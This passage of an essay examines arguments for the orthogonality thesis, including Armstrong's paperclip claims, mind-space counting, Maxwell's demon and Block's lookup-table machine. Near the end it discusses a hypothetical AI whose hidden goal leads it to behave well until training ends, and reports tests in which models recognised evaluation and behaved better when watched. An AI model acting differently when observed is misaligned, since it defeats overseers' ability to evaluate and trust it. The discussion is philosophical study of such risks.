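Armstrong himself says that the later claims on the list all derive from the first and only illustrate how strong it is. If an agent can't exist, no planner, society or evolutionary process can make it, so the critic doesn't have to get seven separate things right. Suppose a critic gives the first claim a 10 per cent chance of being true. If the others follow from it, the chance that all seven are true is also 10 per cent. Treating them as independent, each with a 10 per cent chance, would wrongly give one in ten million. A commenter on Armstrong's draft made the same point informally, saying that the extra conditions didn't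 seem to add any strength.

A claim can sound extreme and still be true. The claims about an efficient algorithm with goal G can also be made about a machine that runs for ever without a source of energy. No such machine can exist, and a being of unlimited intelligence, a human society with a million years to try, aliens and evolution would all fail to produce one. Physicists accept these claims because a well-tested law justifies them. Critics of the thesis have no such law for paperclips, and the problem with their claims is this lack of justification, not how strong they are.

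The list is more useful for showing how the critic could be refuted. If anyone trains an efficient agent with G as its final goal, claims 1 and 6 are false. Claim 4 is the easiest to test, and Armstrong says that it "seems to run counter to everything we know about human nature". He is right about paperclips, which human societies already make in enormous numbers, but claim 4 may well be true if the goal is to produce a file whose SHA-512 hash is 512 zeros.

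Claim 4 also differs from the rest because a society that makes paperclips for money realises the goal without holding it as a final goal. This weakens the claim's support for the thesis, since a critic could admit that claim 4 is false for paperclips and still maintain that no efficient agent could want them for their own sake.

The commenter also thought that claims 3 and 4 might favour the critic, since human societies would accept very few goals in the long term. A footnote in Armstrong's published paper addresses this for claim 3. He imagines a truthful and powerful being who promises never to use the algorithm, but who will reward people if they design it and destroy them if they fail. People would then have a strong motive to design even an agent whose goal they hated.

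### Who has to prove what

In his draft, Armstrong added that until someone produced a goal G with strong arguments that it met all these conditions, "we can assume the Orthogonality statement established in the theoretical case". He left that sentence out of the published paper. That was an improvement, because if nobody has shown either that an agent could pursue a goal or that it couldn't, we don't know whether it could.

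The draft also aims, more modestly, to make people who expect a clever AI to work out the right morality argue for that view instead of assuming it. This is a fair demand. Another commenter thought that naming and defending an "orthogonality thesis" had been a tactical mistake, because this suggested that its defenders had something to prove. In this commenter's view, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that we can infer something about an agent's goals from its superintelligence.

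One reply was that a superintelligence won't be a random choice from all possible minds, because people will build it, probably to make money or to serve human purposes, so we can already guess something about its goals. That is true, but the guess relies on knowing who built the agent and why, and the agent's intelligence by itself still tells us little about its goals.

Brown's debate with Norton shows how much the burden of proof depends on what people already believe. Brown concedes that the burden is on him because his view conflicts with the empiricism of most philosophers of science. If most of them were Platonists, Norton might have had to concede this instead, even though the arguments would have been no better or worse.

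There may still be practical reasons to treat the thesis as true. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* recommends proceeding "as if" it were, since the philosophical objections are uncertain and a mistake could be disastrous. This is good advice, but it isn't evidence that the thesis is true.

### A million bits of possible minds

Another way to argue for strange agents is to count the possible minds. Yudkowsky considers the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ minds that a million bits can describe. He says that "some mind has property P" then has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chances to be true, and "no mind has property P" has as many chances to be false. He calls this argument "exceptionally generic" because it applies equally well to any property, but he still thinks it carries weight.

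Because the argument is so generic, we can test it on properties that we understand. Let P be the ability to correctly tell any other mind which of two buttons it is about to press. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates, so by this argument some mind probably has P. But a few lines of code can take the prediction as input and press the other button. Many minds in the space could include those lines, and no mind can correctly tell them which button they will press. All 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates therefore lack P for the same reason.

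Even without such a contradiction, the number of minds matters only in comparison with how rare the property is. Suppose a mind has P whenever 400,000 of its million bits take particular values. Then 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ minds have it. But if the chance that a mind has P is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹⁰⁰, the expected number of minds with P is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, so even this huge space almost certainly contains none. To know which case applies to wanting paperclips, we would need some idea of how many bits an effective paperclip maximiser requires, and we can't get that by counting minds.

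Yudkowsky also uses the argument to change people's habits of thought, and it works better for that. Someone who asks why an AI would bother with paperclips when it wouldn't enjoy them is assuming that every mind wants to have fun. Remembering how many other kinds of mind are possible should at least make them doubt that assumption.

Counting helps even less in estimating which agents people will make. In his draft, Armstrong proposed a "Bayesian" version of the thesis, according to which, as far as anyone knew at the time, people who could build superintelligences could give them more or less any goal. He expected this version to fail as researchers learned how AI would work. A commenter objected that a Bayesian thinks in probabilities, not possibilities, and that it would clearly be wrong to treat every goal as equally likely. Armstrong agreed to rewrite the section, and the published paper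 doesn't include it.

### Maxwell's demon

Thought experiments about beings with superhuman powers have misled people before, and physicists have argued about one of them for more than a century. In 1871 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that could follow every molecule in a gas. It guards a small hole in a wall between two chambers, and lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. One chamber heats up and the other cools, although the being does no work. This breaks the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy (roughly, disorder) of an isolated system doesn't decrease. Maxwell wanted to show that the law is statistical, and holds only because we can't handle molecules one at a time.

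By the early twentieth century, physicists had seen heat jostle tiny particles, and they began to worry that a machine could do the demon's job. Marian Smoluchowski considered a light trapdoor that molecules can push open from one side only. He argued in 1912 that it would fail, because a door light enough for a molecule to open would flap about from its own heat and let molecules through in both directions.

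Leo Szilard asked in 1929 whether an intelligent operator could do better. He imagined a box containing a single molecule. The operator slides a partition into the middle, which traps the molecule on one side, and then lets the molecule push the partition outwards and lift a weight. The energy comes from the heat of the surroundings, and each cycle reduces their entropy by

k ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant. To attach the weight correctly, however, the operator has to know which side the molecule is on. Szilard proposed that finding out creates at least as much entropy as the engine removes. Later physicists, following Landauer and Charles Bennett, moved the cost to a different step. They argued that the operator could find out for free, but must then erase its record of the answer before starting again, and that erasing one bit creates the missing k ln 2.

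In both explanations, physicists rescued the law by including the demon's own measurements or memory in the accounts. A being that seemed to get something for nothing had only been leaving out its expenses. Norton thinks that they still left most of them out. The partition is also subject to heat, and it jiggles about like Smoluchowski's trapdoor. He calculates that if a molecular process is to end up in its final state rather than its initial one with odds of r to 1, it must create entropy of at least

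ΔS = k ln r

For odds of 20 to 1, this is about 3k, more than four times what the whole cycle gains, and the engine incurs it again at each step. Norton concludes that the focus on measurement and erasure was mistaken, and he doubts that Landauer's principle is correct. Most physicists who write about the demon disagree with him. Norton also disputes a French team's 2012 report that it had confirmed the principle experimentally. According to Nautilus' *How Maxwell’s Demon Continues to Startle Scientists*, physicists now use real versions of the demon to study the physics of information.

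Norton's diagnosis is useful whoever is right about erasure. Readers let a thought experiment leave out distractions such as friction. But Szilard's engine runs on the random motion of heat, so he couldn't consistently ignore that motion in the partition. Similarly, Armstrong may ignore the resources the planner's search would take when he argues that an agent could exist, but he can't ignore the agent's own limits, because the question is about them.

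### The lookup-table mind

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described another imaginary machine, which can hold an hour's typed conversation as sensibly as a person. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block said the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and concluded that intelligent behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence.

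The table would be impossibly large. If the person types only 100 words, chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Hector Levesque gave a simpler example in 2009. A book that listed the answer to every sum of twenty ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, but the instructions for adding them fit on a page. If someone answers such sums correctly from a book of normal size, the book must explain how to add.

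Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that a big enough lookup table can pass any conversation test of limited length. A claim that computers can't pass such a test must therefore be about programs of a reasonable size that run in a reasonable time, which are the programs complexity theory studies.

Block had anticipated the complaint about size, and replied that his machine only had to be logically possible. He was right that behaviour doesn't *logically* guarantee intelligence. But the table can't seriously explain how a machine small enough to exist holds a long and varied conversation, so counting its entries showed that Block's conclusion has little relevance to real machines.

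The same counting both supports and weakens Armstrong's argument. As with the lock, a limit on size stops the planner from choosing an unintelligent lookup table like Block's, but it may also rule out every agent that succeeds.

### One guide among several

Thought experiments can also suggest what future AI systems might do. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022) observes that AI systems often gain abilities that nobody designed, simply because they are larger. This makes current systems an unreliable guide to future ones, and he argues that thought experiments can sometimes reveal behaviour that current systems don't show. His main example is a system that has a different goal from the one its training rewards, and so behaves well until training ends.

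In a follow-up, *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gives each source of predictions a rough weight. Current AI systems get 4, complex systems in general get 3 and thought experiments get 2. Six other sources, including evolution and the economy, share 1.7, so thought experiments get about 19 per cent of the total. He would accept giving thought experiments twice the weight of current systems, but he thinks a ratio of five to one in either direction is indefensible. If one of his three main sources suggests a hypothesis that he can't strongly rule out after an hour's thought, he gives at least a 30 per cent chance that the other two will eventually support it.

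A commenter fairly objected that such weights mean little without a specific question, since future systems will probably resemble humans in some ways and not in others. A single working example would be stronger evidence that an agent *can* exist than any number of predictions. If the question is what the next model will do, a thought experiment can mostly suggest what to look for.

Later evidence partly supports Steinhardt. The models that OpenAI and Apollo Research tested often recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did, which resembles his example. But finding out how often this happened took experiments, and those experiments haven't shown that the models had a hidden final goal.

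### A test for arguments from an imagined planner

An argument that an agent can exist because an unlimited planner would design it carries weight if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Is the conclusion only about the agent, and not about how anyone would find it?
2. Does the argument count everything the agent itself has to store, compute and do?
3. Is there some reason, apart from the planner's abilities, to think that a design within those limits would do well?
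4. Would the reasoning break down for a goal that we know to be impossible?

Human factories provide the reason needed to answer question 3 for an agent that realises the paperclip goal, but only part of the reason for an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake. Nobody has offered a reason in the case of 512 zeros.
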